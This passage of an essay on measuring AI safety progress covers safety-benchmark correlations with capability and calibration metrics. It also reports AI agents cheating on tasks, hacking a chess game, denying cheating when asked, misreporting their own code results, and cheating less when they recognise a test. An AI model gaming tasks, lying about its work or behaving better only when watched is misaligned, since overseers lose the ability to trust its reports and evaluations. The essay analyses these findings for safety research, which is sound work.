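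A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Squaring a score or shifting its zero point doesn't change the ranking, so this method avoids the problem of units, but it can't measure how fast anything improved.

The table gives some of the results. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score lower.

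| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
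| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave better, at least on the table's tests of conduct.

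Two measures of calibration could also give opposite results. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% confident, while another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.09, because the second is more accurate. Among chat models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

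Companies sometimes choose the measure that makes their models look safer. BBQ also includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, and scores on these had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators meant these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but *Safetywashing* criticises Google DeepMind for reporting scores on them as evidence of safety.

### Strong inflow or poor measure

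A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability could reflect real gains in safety. If the companies are right that capability progress makes safety researchers more productive, more capable models should also be safer, and a good safety benchmark would track capability closely. But the same correlation would appear if the benchmark were just another capability test, as critics of safetywashing suspect.

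Some benchmarks used in safety research fairly clearly measure capability rather than safety. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 77.7% with capability. Researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, but a model's own score rises when the model learns more science, whether or not anyone has become better at supervising it.

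Base models have had only pretraining, and developers apply most of their safety methods in later training. Even so, among base models, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 69.7% with capability, and MT-Bench scores 64.2%. Most of the association on these two benchmarks therefore probably doesn't come from safety research. If capability alone makes models less likely to repeat misconceptions, people benefit, but the gain reduces how much safety knowledge they need without adding to what they have.

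A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either, because one full of random errors would also have a low correlation. To tell an inflow from a poor measure, researchers could apply the same safety method to weaker and stronger models. If there were an inflow, the method would help the stronger models more, even after subtracting any improvement they showed without it. The researchers would also need to check that the benchmark predicts failures in real use.

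### Cheating and honesty in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full *Safetywashing* analysis on 2026 models. Newer studies instead look at what AI agents do when they can cheat, which is closer to the behaviour safety researchers worry about.

At first, cheating got worse as models improved. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88%. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

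By December the best results had improved a lot. The safety company Gray Swan gave leading models 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a wide gap between recent models suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models and doesn't disappear just because AI in general has advanced.

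o3's 88% and Astra's 0.8% come from completely different tasks, so they shouldn't be read as one falling trend. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) makes a fairer comparison between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on the same task, which offered a tempting shortcut. In some runs, an extra line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

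| Model | Cheating without the extra line | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less both with and without the extra line telling it about the test, but it also reacted far more to that line. Some of the improvement without the line may therefore have come from runs in which the model guessed it was being tested. On other tasks, it misreported the numbers in its own code, and peralice thought it lied and overclaimed about as often as the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work.

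The problem affects more than one model. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

Models can appear to become safer just because they recognise more tests. Suppose a model cheats 30% of the time when it thinks a task is real and 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured cheating rate is 24.4%. If its successor cheats at the same two rates but recognises four-fifths of the tests, the measured rate drops to 7.6%. The error grows with capability, so safety scores become less reliable as they improve.

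There is less evidence on how robustness, a model's resistance to people who try to trick it into breaking its rules, has changed across generations. OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing disguised harmful requests, but attackers also improve, and a test made up of old tricks would not measure that.

### Applying the three meanings

There is reasonable evidence for continued growth. Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor on the same task, and in 2026 automated researchers made progress on all ten of the known failures they worked on. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives another reason to think that progress has not been fading. Models had arguably passed the point where people could supervise them reliably at scale, which might have halted progress on alignment. But alignment kept improving,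 partly because models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers could use them to monitor one another. Without an index of safety knowledge, though, nobody can say whether g_S is rising or falling.

For matched growth there is no usable evidence either way. On peralice's set of tempting tasks, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these rates reflect real behaviour and that capability knowledge doubled between the two models. The pace ratio then depends on how we express the improvement:

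| Measure of safety | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Improvement | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs without cheating | 70% | 90% | 1.3-fold | 0.36 |
| Runs per case of cheating | 3.3 | 10 | 3-fold | 1.58 |
| Honest runs per case of cheating | 2.3 | 9 | 3.9-fold | 1.95 |

All three rows describe the same behaviour, yet safety is far behind in the first and well ahead in the other two.

Researchers could tell whether safety research has matched the growth of capabilities if they could measure both fields by their effect on danger. If a year's new capabilities raised the danger by 60% and that year's safety work cut it by 30%, the danger would end the year 12% higher, and safety research would have fallen behind. But on this scale matched growth is the same as sufficiency, since both require that the danger not rise.

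The evidence on whether safety progress has been sufficient is mostly expert judgement, and most of it is negative. Barak thinks models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He drew his "fake" graphs from intuition instead of data. A hypothetical example shows how both parts of his view can be true. If a model's cheating rate fell from 30% to 10% while people gave it ten times as many tasks, the number of cheats would more than triple. Each cheat would also do more harm if the new tasks were more important.

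Barak lists dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack as unsolved problems. He also disagrees with people who think current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research, because companies will keep using AI for higher-stakes work before that research is finished. He thinks the worst news is that society isn't preparing for AI. Weak institutions increase the amount of safety knowledge needed, even if the models stay the same.

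OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, saying that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). The statement is more credible because an AI company has commercial reasons to say the opposite, although a company that wants limits on its rivals could also have reasons to make it.

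On the same day, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Six cases would be alarming in a thousand tasks but very few in a billion. If companies regularly published the number of tasks alongside the number and severity of failures, outsiders could track the failure rate in real use. Companies would still miss some failures, but a model couldn't lower that rate just by behaving better when it recognises a test.
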